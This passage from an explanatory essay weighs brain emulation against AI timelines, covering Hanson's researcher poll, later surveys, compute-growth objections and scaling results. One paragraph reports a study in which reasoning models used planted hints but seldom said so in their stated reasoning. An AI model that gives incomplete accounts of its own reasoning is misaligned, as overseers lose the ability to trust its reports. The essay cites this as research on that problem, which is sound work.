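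One study suggests that researchers can instead infer what neurons do from their structure. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same tissue with an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Synapse size is visible in any good connectome. But nobody has shown that a scan can reveal everything needed to model a neuron, including its mix of ion channels and its response to chemical signals.

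### The rules for learning

Learning is harder still, because the missing information concerns change. Modellers do have candidate rules. In the best known, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires shortly after. If Δt is the time from the first neuron's spike to the second's, the change in strength is:

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) when Δt is positive, and Δw = −B e^(Δt/τ) when it is negative

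The constants A and B set the size of the change, and τ is typically tens of milliseconds. The rule is simple to program, but it fails to predict what happens when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Researchers have proposed versions based on several spikes together or on the flow of calcium into the cell. A brain may well use different rules in different cells, and some changes take days or weeks.

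To find the right rule for a synapse, an experimenter would want to know its strength before learning, the activity of both neurons during learning, and its strength afterwards. Electron and expansion microscopy can map every synapse in a piece of brain, but they need dead tissue and capture it in only one state, so they cannot follow a synapse through learning. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individuals differ so much that the effects of a single lesson would be hard to pick out. Electrical recordings can follow a few living synapses, but not usually for the hours or days that memories take to become stable. Live imaging is improving, but Zanichelli and colleagues think the field largely cannot yet track structural changes reliably.

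A copy that can't learn might still feed or groom correctly, as Shiu's model does. But it couldn't be used to test rules of learning, and errors in those rules could take weeks of simulated time to appear.

### Scale, data and insight

The shortage of data that Zanichelli and colleagues stress affects models of every size. Data on both wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, and usually lack molecular information. The team scored existing models on ten features, and none did well on all of them. No model described here meets their minimum standard for an emulation, which includes complete wiring, neurons with several compartments, interacting chemical signals, and synapses that can form and disappear.

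Their diagnosis fits the evidence, but they are not neutral. Shiu is one of the five authors, and people who build models from data have a professional reason to think that more data will make the models work. Besides leaving open which biological details are necessary, they do acknowledge that the field has no agreed test of whether an emulation has succeeded. The remaining gaps look like this:

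| Gap | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with a human number of neurons | Scale | Supercomputers already run simple versions slowly |
| Recording and stimulating every neuron in a worm, young fish or fly | Data | The methods exist but cover too few neurons, too slowly or too briefly |
| Combining wiring, activity and molecules from one animal | Data | Laboratories have combined wiring and activity, and can label molecules |
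| Connecting a brain model to a body | Mostly data | New fly maps include the nerve cord, but the strength of the signals is unknown |
| Working out what a neuron does from its structure | Data and insight | Size predicts a synapse's strength, but nobody can yet predict a whole neuron's behaviour |
| Deciding which details to include | Data, perhaps insight | Experiments can test known candidates but may miss unknown ones |
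| Finding the rules for learning | Insight and new instruments | No method follows all the synapses in a brain as they change |

The computing gap is the easiest to quantify. Asimov Press estimates that the simplest useful model would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and 20,000 for a human, and would run slowly because the chips spend most of their time moving data. More detailed neurons would require many more processors, but companies already build data centres of that size for AI.

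Researchers can already test on a small scale how well structure predicts function. In 2025, they mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in which they had recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive. A team could build a model from the wiring alone and check how well it predicted the recordings. If such predictions became accurate as the training data grew, the obstacle would be a lack of data. If they stopped improving while still inaccurate, researchers would have to work out what the scans were missing.

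## Hanson's poll of AI researchers and the forecast of slow AI

Even if brain emulation needs new ideas, it could still arrive before AI built from scratch. Hanson expects such AI to take a long time because he thinks intelligence consists of a great many separate abilities, which programmers have to build and improve bit by bit. Others also expect a long wait, but because they think the field lacks a fundamental idea.

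These views lead to different forecasts even when they agree about the average wait. Hanson explained why in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If human-level AI depends on one idea that could occur to somebody at any time, the chance of it arriving is about one in 200 each year, or 39 per cent over the next century, which is roughly the time Hanson allows for emulation. If it instead needs thousands of small improvements, good and bad years largely cancel out, and it is very unlikely to arrive a hundred years early.

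A missing insight is therefore a fairly weak reason to bet on emulation, because somebody might have the insight next year. If Hanson is right that AI improves through slow accumulation, that is a better reason.

### Innovation in small steps

Hanson relies on research about innovation in general, which finds that most of its value comes from many small improvements. One example is the best locomotive in each year since about 1800. Speed and efficiency sometimes jumped, but the largest jumps account for only a small part of the total improvement. A big idea also usually needs many small ones before it works well.

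He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern because the brain seems to contain many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one. In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he compares the modules to industries. Google's software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one in the world economy.

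Open Philanthropy's staff saw some chance that a few more advances as significant as deep learning would be enough for human-level AI. They did not assume that the finished system would be simple. A few insights might produce a program that learns very well and becomes complex by learning. This is a serious objection to Hanson's view, because his evidence about brains and economies suggests that capable systems are complicated, but not that people have to write every part by hand.

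Hanson would reconsider his forecast of slow AI if citations in recent machine learning were spread unusually unevenly among papers, though he did not expect them to be. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he cites a finding that most disciplines show the same spread between obscure and famous papers once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year. He would expect a field that advances in unusually large leaps to have an unusually uneven spread.

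He proposed the test during a dispute about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying human games and overtook earlier programs that had studied them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that AI can advance in leaps. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should do little to change anyone's estimate of how common large earthquakes are, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

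Hanson discusses a weakness of the citation test in an addition to his post. Citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of attention whether it was a minor improvement or a revolution, and every field would show the same spread. Hanson thought this unlikely, but the spread is so similar across disciplines that this explanation is at least as plausible as the view that citations measure the size of advances.

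### Whom Hanson asked

To estimate how many small steps are left, Hanson turned to people with long experience of AI. In 2012, 21 years after presenting a paper at a major AI conference, he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI and considered how much had changed. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 601 of its 2,247 sentences (27 per cent) as true, and only 8 per cent as describing an important event in the video.

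Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few other people at a conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events for the same estimate, and added their answers to the post.

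Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in the previous twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level abilities. He often also learned whether progress had sped up. He wanted them to judge the subfield as researchers had defined it twenty years earlier because, in hindsight, anyone can define an area that has made great progress.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
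|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability and uncertainty | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not reported |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not reported |
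| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level at the start | Not reported |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not reported |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
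| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level at the start, now well past it | Not reported |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not reported |

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an answer in 2014 that does not fit the table. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that much progress was still needed on answering deeper questions.

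The sample is small and uneven. Meese studies human vision, so his answer may be about neuroscience rather than AI. Boden's answer doesn't cover a particular subfield. Hanson didn't define human-level ability, so each respondent used their own definition.

According to two answers, computers had matched or passed people at constraint satisfaction by the mid-1990s. Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that obeys a set of rules, such as a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. General AI was still a long way off then, which fits Hanson's belief that human-level AI needs many separate abilities. The answers also show how unevenly the subfields had developed, which makes it hard to average them into one figure for the whole of AI.

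In his talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson sums up the typical answer as 5 to 10 per cent with no noticeable acceleration. That summary fits the earlier answers better than the later ones. Of the nine entries that mention a change of pace, four report acceleration, three report none and two report a slowdown. Only one of the five entries from before 2015 reports acceleration, compared with three of the four from 2015 onwards. Those three respondents all said it had begun within the previous five years, when deep learning was spreading through the field.

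AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still says that only one respondent observed acceleration, although its table lists all four who did. The sentence was probably correct when the page appeared in December 2014, since Dollar was then the only one.

### From 5 per cent to four centuries

To turn such an answer into a date, Hanson assumes that progress continues at the same average rate. If a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t/f years, and the time left is:

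t/f − t

Mitchell answered that the subfield had come 5 per cent of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years. Twenty of those years had passed by 2012, so the subfield would reach human level 380 years later, in 2392, which is 372 years from 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* also gives 372 years as the median for the whole poll.

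Hanson uses the same arithmetic, with answers of 10 and 5 per cent, to estimate that the typical subfield will take two to four centuries. He adds in an Overcoming Bias post that most subfields should take even longer, and he argues in his book that a broadly capable AI probably needs human-level abilities in most of them.

Small differences between answers change the forecast greatly. An answer of 20 per cent leaves 80 years, 10 per cent leaves 180, and 1 per cent leaves 1,980. Cardie's answer for language implies human-level ability in 2093, while Kautz's implies 2196. Probably nobody can judge the distance to human ability precisely enough to choose between these dates, especially without a unit for measuring it.

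Hanson's method is only partly what he calls an outside view, a forecast based on the past record rather than the details of the case. The twenty years are a matter of record, but the fraction depends on a judgment about how much work remains, which is the kind of detail an outside view is supposed to avoid.

Researchers also change that judgment as they learn. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* observes that as AI solves problems, people's idea of human-level AI expands, so the goal seems to recede. Suppose a researcher once thought a task had 100 parts, solves 40 of them, and then finds that there are 400. The researcher would now honestly answer 10 per cent. Hanson could reply that the researcher has learned how hard the problem always was. But if the list keeps growing, the answers will stay low however much the field achieves, and it will be wrong to assume a constant rate.

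### A larger survey in 2016

A few years after Hanson began his poll, a larger group of researchers answered a similar question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of people who had published at machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, so only 111 answered the one about fractional progress (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016).

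Survey participants considered the area in which they had worked longest. They estimated what fraction of the distance it had covered so far between its state when they started and roughly human-level ability at its tasks. Hanson's question covered a fixed period of twenty years, but here the period depended on when each participant had started, so a newcomer might be describing only two or three years.

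AI Impacts left out four answers from people whose areas had already reached human level, and extrapolated the rest in the same way as Hanson's:

| Group | Answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's poll | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The overall figure of 36 years is about a tenth of Hanson's. Two-thirds of the participants also said progress in their subfield was accelerating, so 36 years may be too long if that continues.

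Experience explains part of the difference. Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he only asked people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested limiting the 2016 sample in the same way. This raised the median to 142 years, still less than half of Hanson's figure, but with only eight answers, one or two different respondents could have changed it a lot. The choice of subfields may account for some of the rest, because the 2016 survey covered only machine learning and left out fields such as knowledge representation and analogical reasoning.

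AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans give longer estimates. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, or most of the progress may really be recent. The second alone could produce a large gap, even if everyone judged progress perfectly. If a subfield covered 5 per cent of the distance between 1996 and 2011, and another 10 per cent by 2016, someone who joined in 1996 would report 15 per cent in twenty years, which leaves 113 years at that rate. Someone who joined in 2011 would report 10 of the remaining 95 points in five years, which leaves about 42. The veteran's longer record consists mostly of a slower period that may be over.

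The survey answers are not entirely consistent either. People who named machine learning as a whole gave answers implying 32 years, compared with 44 for people who named narrower areas such as robotics. But if machine learning as a whole reached human level, its parts presumably would have too. Like Hanson's respondents, the participants evidently did not share a measure of progress.

### Whether to trust the veterans

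Researchers who are asked directly when human-level AI will arrive usually say in 40 or 50 years. Hanson told AI Impacts that he does not believe these estimates, because they change with the wording of the question. In one survey, people gave much later dates for when most workers would lose their jobs than for when computers could do almost everything. Hanson considers this inconsistent, since employers would presumably use computers that could do the work more cheaply.

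Hanson explains this with a psychological theory about near and distant thinking. People tend to rely on simple theories and overlook details when they think about something broad and far away, but they notice the difficulties when it is close to them. For example, a person may be sure they will have a happy marriage one day but much less sure that their current relationship will last the week. Asking researchers when AI will arrive invites distant thinking. If they instead describe twenty years of work on their own problems, they will remember the obstacles that nobody has overcome.

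Veterans probably do know more about the obstacles, but the 2016 survey gives some evidence against the rest of this defence. Its organisers asked about fractional progress in people's own subfields, and also when there would be an even chance of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer to the second question was 40 years, or 2056, and AI Impacts calculated the same year from the answers about fractional progress. If thinking about their own subfields corrected people's optimism, the subfield answers should have given a much later date. The form of the question apparently didn't make a large difference in this survey, although experience did.

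The blogger Scott Alexander criticised Hanson's choice of evidence in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of his own informal conversations, which made AI look distant. But he does not seem to have asked any neuroscientist when scanning and simulating a brain would become possible, and relied instead on a few hopeful articles by futurists. Alexander calls this an extreme case of "isolated demands for rigor".

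A strong criticism of the forecast that emulation will come first is that its two time estimates come from different methods. Hanson extrapolated AI progress from the judgments of veteran researchers, but treated his estimate for emulation as a plausible guess. For a fair comparison, he would have had to ask veteran neuroscientists what fraction of the distance to a working copy of a brain their field had covered in twenty years.

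Hanson did not answer the complaint when he replied to the review. In his Overcoming Bias post *Alexander on Age of Em*, he treats the likelihood of his scenario as a secondary topic on which he claims less expertise, and defends his account of what would follow if cheap emulations arrived.

Open Philanthropy judged the poll in much the same way in a 2016 review of AI forecasts. It faulted surveys that did not choose their participants by objective criteria, and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example. It preferred Müller and Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

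Peter McCluskey is more sympathetic in Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016). He accepts that careful sampling reduces one kind of error, but points out that forecasters also make large errors by ignoring the past record. He checked the advice of the forecasting experts Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, found no support for relying on either method alone, and would prefer to use both along with others.

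McCluskey also asks what a subfield is. If it is a set of tasks AI must be able to do, such as seeing or using language, the median is informative, and the slowest subfields may matter even more. But if it is one strategy for building intelligence, a few successful strategies could make the median one obsolete. His example is genetic algorithms, which neural networks were already outperforming on larger problems. Hanson's list seems to include both kinds. Hanson's rule of judging subfields as they were twenty years earlier prevents people from redefining them around recent successes, but it keeps dead ends on the list. McCluskey gave Hanson about a 15 per cent chance of being basically right about the timing of AI built from scratch.

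### Exponential growth and the missing 95 per cent

Mark Xu made a more fundamental objection in 2021, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. He argued that even if every answer in the poll was accurate, a constant rate of progress is a bad assumption when the resources behind it grow exponentially.

Xu illustrates this with money. One dollar that grows by 10 per cent a year becomes $1 billion after about 217 years and $10 billion after about 241. At $1 billion, the owner is a tenth of the way to $10 billion, so Hanson's method would multiply 217 by ten and give a total of about 2,170 years, nine times the actual time. The error disappears if the owner measures progress in powers of ten. On that scale, a tenth of the way is $10, which the account reaches after about 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives 240 years, which is about right.

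Brain mapping shows how badly a forecast can fail when it assumes a constant rate of progress. Between 2008 and 2025, researchers went from mapping tiny samples of mouse brain to mapping a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. At that rate, the rest would take more than 8,000 years. Nobody forecasts that, because microscopes and tracing software keep getting faster. Forecasters who allow for such acceleration in brain emulation should consider allowing for it in AI too.

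The computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years before the poll began. If that growth brought 5 per cent of the distance, and the rest takes another 372 years of the same, the resources at the end are enormous. Xu and Shulman estimate them as follows:

- The price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, the same money would buy more than 10^48 times as much.
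- The world economy grows by 3.5 per cent a year. If spending on the largest AI projects keeps pace, it grows more than 10^5 times.
- Multiplied together, these give roughly 10^53 times as much computing for a single project.

Training GPT-3, the leading language model when Xu wrote, took about 10^23 operations, so a project in the 2390s would use about 10^76. Xu knows that physical limits rule this out, but he mainly wants to compare the figure with evolution, which produced human brains with vastly less computation and no designer. It is very hard to see why engineers should need so much more.

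He concludes that researchers' sense of progress must rise slowly at first and quickly near the end. In evolution, for example, chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 per cent of the time had passed and more than 90 per cent of the growth in brain size had taken place. But most people would probably say an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was much less than 90 per cent of the way to human level. If a field's progress looks like that, human-level AI could be fairly near even if researchers answer 5 per cent.

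The objection also applies to the eight veterans in the 2016 survey. Their figure of 142 years implies a project of about 10^43 operations, which Xu finds more arguable but still extremely high. The shorter estimates of a few decades are affected too, partly because they could be too short. In the years before the survey, the computing used for the largest AI models had grown about tenfold a year, which cannot continue for thirty years. If progress depended on that growth, it might slow when the growth does.

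### If computing is not the bottleneck

A defender of the poll can reply that a lack of computing power may not be what holds AI back. If nobody knows how to write the software, unlimited computing power would not produce human-level AI today. The 10^53 is then only the amount that would be available by the time programmers had finished, if computers kept improving, and not an amount that AI needs.

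The reply works best for people who think a fundamental idea is missing. But they have no reason to expect progress at a constant rate, so they cannot use the poll to predict a date. Hanson's forecast depends on a constant rate, and he also believes that better hardware helps people write better software. In Overcoming Bias he writes that hardware partly drives progress in AI, and he expects that progress to slow as hardware progress does. In his book he goes further and suggests that better hardware made the improvements in algorithms possible. McCluskey thinks this claim is more likely wrong than right, because the one study Hanson cites shows hardware and algorithms improving at similar rates and does not consider whether one caused the other.

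Later research partly supports Hanson on this point but does not help his forecast. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test, so researchers could not simply find them on small machines and scale them up. If ideas depend on computing in this way, exponential growth in computing should also help researchers find ideas, and Xu's objection applies to ideas as well as computing.

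Another review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, contrasts innovations that help mainly in very large systems with the discovery of many new algorithms. This is a problem for the view that AI advances by slow accumulation, because a few methods that improve with scale could account for progress that looks from outside like thousands of separate steps.

### Counting in doublings

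In one version of his forecast, Hanson partly avoids the problem by measuring the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the world economy instead of years. The economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain about twenty doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through, ten would remain. Hanson thinks an economy of emulations might double every month, in which case AI built from scratch would need only another ten months.

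Hanson introduced this calculation to answer people who thought AI would follow emulations so quickly that the age of emulations was not worth studying. Emulations would run much faster than people, so he expects even ten months to contain at least ten centuries of their experience. The calculation also shows that he believes AI needs the amount of innovation that accompanies a millionfold growth of the economy, rather than a fixed three hundred years.

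This claim is more reasonable than the one Xu attacks, and it depends on a different assumption. Hanson expects AI to keep its place relative to other industries, so that each doubling of the economy yields a similar amount of progress in AI. If investors moved a much larger share of the world's money and talent into AI, the field's resources would double many times while the economy doubled once.

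In his review, Alexander expected a richer world with more AI research to make faster progress. Hanson argues in the book that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress. Alexander complained that the study Hanson cited for this was about government spending on crop research. McCluskey noticed that elsewhere in the book Hanson also cites a study of total research spending in 30 countries.

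In his blog post, Hanson adds that where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. By this rule, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. A subfield that had covered 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years would then cover 5 per cent every two years, and finish the remaining 95 per cent in 38. Hanson would object that most innovation does not come from formal research, so the real effect should be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller for the forecast to remain in centuries.

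Hanson has since shortened his own forecast. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was among the latest demonstrations, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and was fairly sure it would not arrive within thirty years. He still thought emulation was more likely to get there first, but only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models.

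## Whether deep learning has refuted the argument

The AI half of the argument combines four claims: that nobody can measure how far AI has to go, that it needs new ideas, that nobody can schedule those ideas, and that progress will be slow. Deep learning could have refuted one of these without refuting the others. The claim that progress will be slow is the easiest to check, because Hanson's poll implies dates.

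### The polled subfields in 2026

Based on the answers AI Impacts lists, the subfields would reach human level in the years below if progress continued at the rate each respondent reported.

| Answer | Implied year of human level | State of the subfield by 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 20% (Cardie, 2013) | 2093 | Models answer nearly all questions that people find easy |
| Language, 10% (Kautz, 2016) | 2196 | The same |
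| Knowledge representation, 10% (Shanahan, 2012) | 2192 | Language models do much of its job by other means |
| Analogy, 5% (Mitchell, 2012) | 2392 | Models match people's accuracy on some text puzzles |
| Early human vision, 5% (Meese, 2014) | 2394 | AI vision is good but lags behind AI's use of text |
| Grasping, under 1% (Dollar, 2014) | After 3990 | Robots tidy unfamiliar rooms, with frequent mistakes |
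| Explanation, under 0.5% (Husfeldt, 2017) | After 5990 | Fluent, but unreliable about a model's own reasons |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about language. Cardie's answer amounts to one percentage point a year, so by 2026 the field should have covered 33 per cent of the distance to human level. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. If that counts as roughly human level, Cardie's date is 67 years too late and Kautz's 170.

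A strict judge could refuse to count it, because the same five models averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. But even if the judge put language at 80 per cent of the distance, the field would have covered 60 points in 13 years, more than four times the rate that Cardie reported.

Knowledge representation is harder to score. In 2012, the year of Shanahan's answer, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical question is "If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too small, what is too small?" Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that language models were scoring above 90 per cent by 2019, though they do not accept that the models therefore have common sense. Twenty years before Shanahan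 answered, the subfield mostly meant writing facts and rules in formal logic for programs to reason with. That project never came near human level. Shanahan may have judged it correctly, but the answer would still be a poor guide to when machines could use everyday knowledge, because a different method replaced it.

Mitchell's answer on analogy is also the median of the whole poll, and Mitchell has since tested this ability in AI models. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. But when asked to state the rule, the models relied on superficial features of the grids more often than people did, and their accuracy fell sharply when they received the puzzles as images.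 This is much less than full human ability, but it is very hard to reconcile with progress of a quarter of a percentage point a year, which would put the field at about 8.5 per cent of the way to human ability in 2026.

Meese studied human vision, so that answer cannot be scored as a forecast about AI. Computer vision has advanced a great deal, and by 2015 programs could sort photographs into a thousand categories with slightly fewer errors than a person. But vision is still a weak point for AI. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

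Dollar's answer on grasping comes closest to being right. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting away dishes and making beds in homes that were not in their training data, which no robot could do when Dollar answered. The robots were slow and often failed. No one knows whether this is 2 per cent or 20 per cent of the progress needed to match a human hand, but robots are still far clumsier than people.

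Whether Husfeldt's pessimism was reasonable depends on what the AI is supposed to explain. A chatbot can explain photosynthesis to a child about as well as most adults can, but it is less reliable at explaining its own decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. If Husfeldt meant explaining its own decisions, his pessimism was reasonable, although no sensible extrapolation leads to the year 5990.

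The respondents' reports were more accurate than the forecast. Kautz correctly reported that progress in language had sped up in the previous five years. The extrapolation left out this important acceleration and produced the larger of the two misses on language. Dollar also reported acceleration. The forecast's main error was to assume a constant rate, which Xu's objection about computing power had already made doubtful.

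*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey that asked researchers a similar question. The same kind of arithmetic put human-level performance in the respondents' own areas a median of 19 years away, compared with 380 years for the median answer in Hanson's poll. Sixty per cent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17 per cent said it had been faster in the first half. These results need the same caution as the 2016 survey, since many of the respondents had not been in the field long.

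Even these respondents were too cautious about mathematics. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, and respondents gave six of them less than even odds of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical questions. Within three years, AI proved a result on one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists*, describes the fear and excitement this caused among mathematicians. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November 2026.

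Hanson's forecast has not been proven false, since its date is far in the future and AI in late 2026 still falls short of doing nearly all the mental work people can. But the rates of progress behind the forecast were wrong by large factors in the subfields where AI has advanced most, including the two or three that matter most for office work. A forecast of centuries now needs a different argument.

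### What researchers can measure

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom complained that AI had no clear measure of how far it had left to go. There are now several measures of how fast it is improving. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024.

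METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, uses a more intuitive unit. It times human professionals on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what this method could measure, because METR could not design standard tasks long enough for them to fail. They often finished work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

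Starting from 16 hours, seven more doublings at four months each would take 28 months and give about 2,000 hours, or one working year. This doesn't give a date for human-level AI, because nobody knows whether a model that could program alone for a year would be human-level AI or only a very good programmer. Wiblin adds that the tasks are unusually well specified, and that the human professionals are new to the code, while an employee who knew it might need a tenth of the time in some cases. Success half the time is also a low standard. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so retrying helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

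Kelly and colleagues similarly complain that benchmarks in general measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. Sandberg and Bostrom's claim therefore still holds in a narrower form. Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving more precisely than people in 2008 would have guessed, but they still have no agreed measure of how much work remains.

### The case that AI was an engineering problem

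If AI needed only engineering, a method that worked on a small scale should have kept improving as people added machines and money. This is close to what happened with language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes and found that their errors in predicting text fell along smooth curves as the networks, the training text and the computing power grew. Some of the curves held over a more than ten-million-fold increase in scale.

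Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the result with more than 400 training runs. One of their formulas is:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the amount of training text. E, A and B are constants the team fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word.

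Making N ten times larger divides the second term by about 2.2, and making D ten times larger divides the third by about 1.9. The computation required is proportional to N times D, so doing both takes a hundred times as much and roughly halves the avoidable error. By most standards that is a very small improvement for so much computation, but it is extremely reliable, so a company can predict the improvement before deciding whether to pay for it. OpenAI similarly predicted GPT-4's final loss before finishing the model, using runs that took no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

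Companies did pay for much more computing. Training AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations on two gaming graphics cards. Eight years later, GPT-3 took more than half a million times as many operations. Wiblin reports that the computing available for AI worldwide is now tripling every year.

The late-2025 improvement in coding agents is perhaps the best recent evidence for scale. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade, but two months later he reversed his view. Critics had listed abilities that agents lacked, such as continuing to learn after training. As far as Wiblin could tell, AI companies had made no progress on any of these. They had used more data, computing and reinforcement learning, and each step of a long task had become reliable enough for the whole task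 to succeed.

Steady improvement at individual steps can look like a sudden ability to do the whole job. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each right 98 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct itself, it finishes the job about 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it finishes about 61 per cent of the time.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI, researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, and general methods that could use more computing kept beating those programs. On this view, the central method is old. Researchers popularised the standard way of training networks in 1986, and Yann LeCun's group used it in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. By the test used for emulation, image recognition was arguably an engineering problem from then on, although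 hardly anyone knew it.

### The case that it took insight

That last example also shows the weakness of the case. A billion dollars in 2008 would have bought larger networks, but larger networks of that period trained badly. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) demonstrated the problem by comparing ordinary networks of 20 and 56 layers. The deeper one did worse, even on the images it had trained on. The researchers' solution was to let each group of layers add a correction to its input instead of replacing it. With this change, they trained a 152-layer network that won the year's main image-recognition contest.

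Progress in language needed its own new idea, the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before, so adding processors did little to speed up a single sentence. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which lets many processors work in parallel. It also uses long passages better. Kaplan and colleagues found that an older type of network could match transformers on the early words of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The famous scaling curves are mostly for transformers, so nobody in 2015 could have achieved the same gains just by spending more.

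Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the most recent example. The method gives a model problems whose answers a program can check, lets it make many attempts, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training an existing language model this way raised its score on a qualifying contest for the US mathematics olympiad from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning and check its own work, although nobody had shown it how. The mathematics of reinforcement learning was decades old, but how well it worked on language models was a discovery, since earlier attempts had given little reason to expect it.

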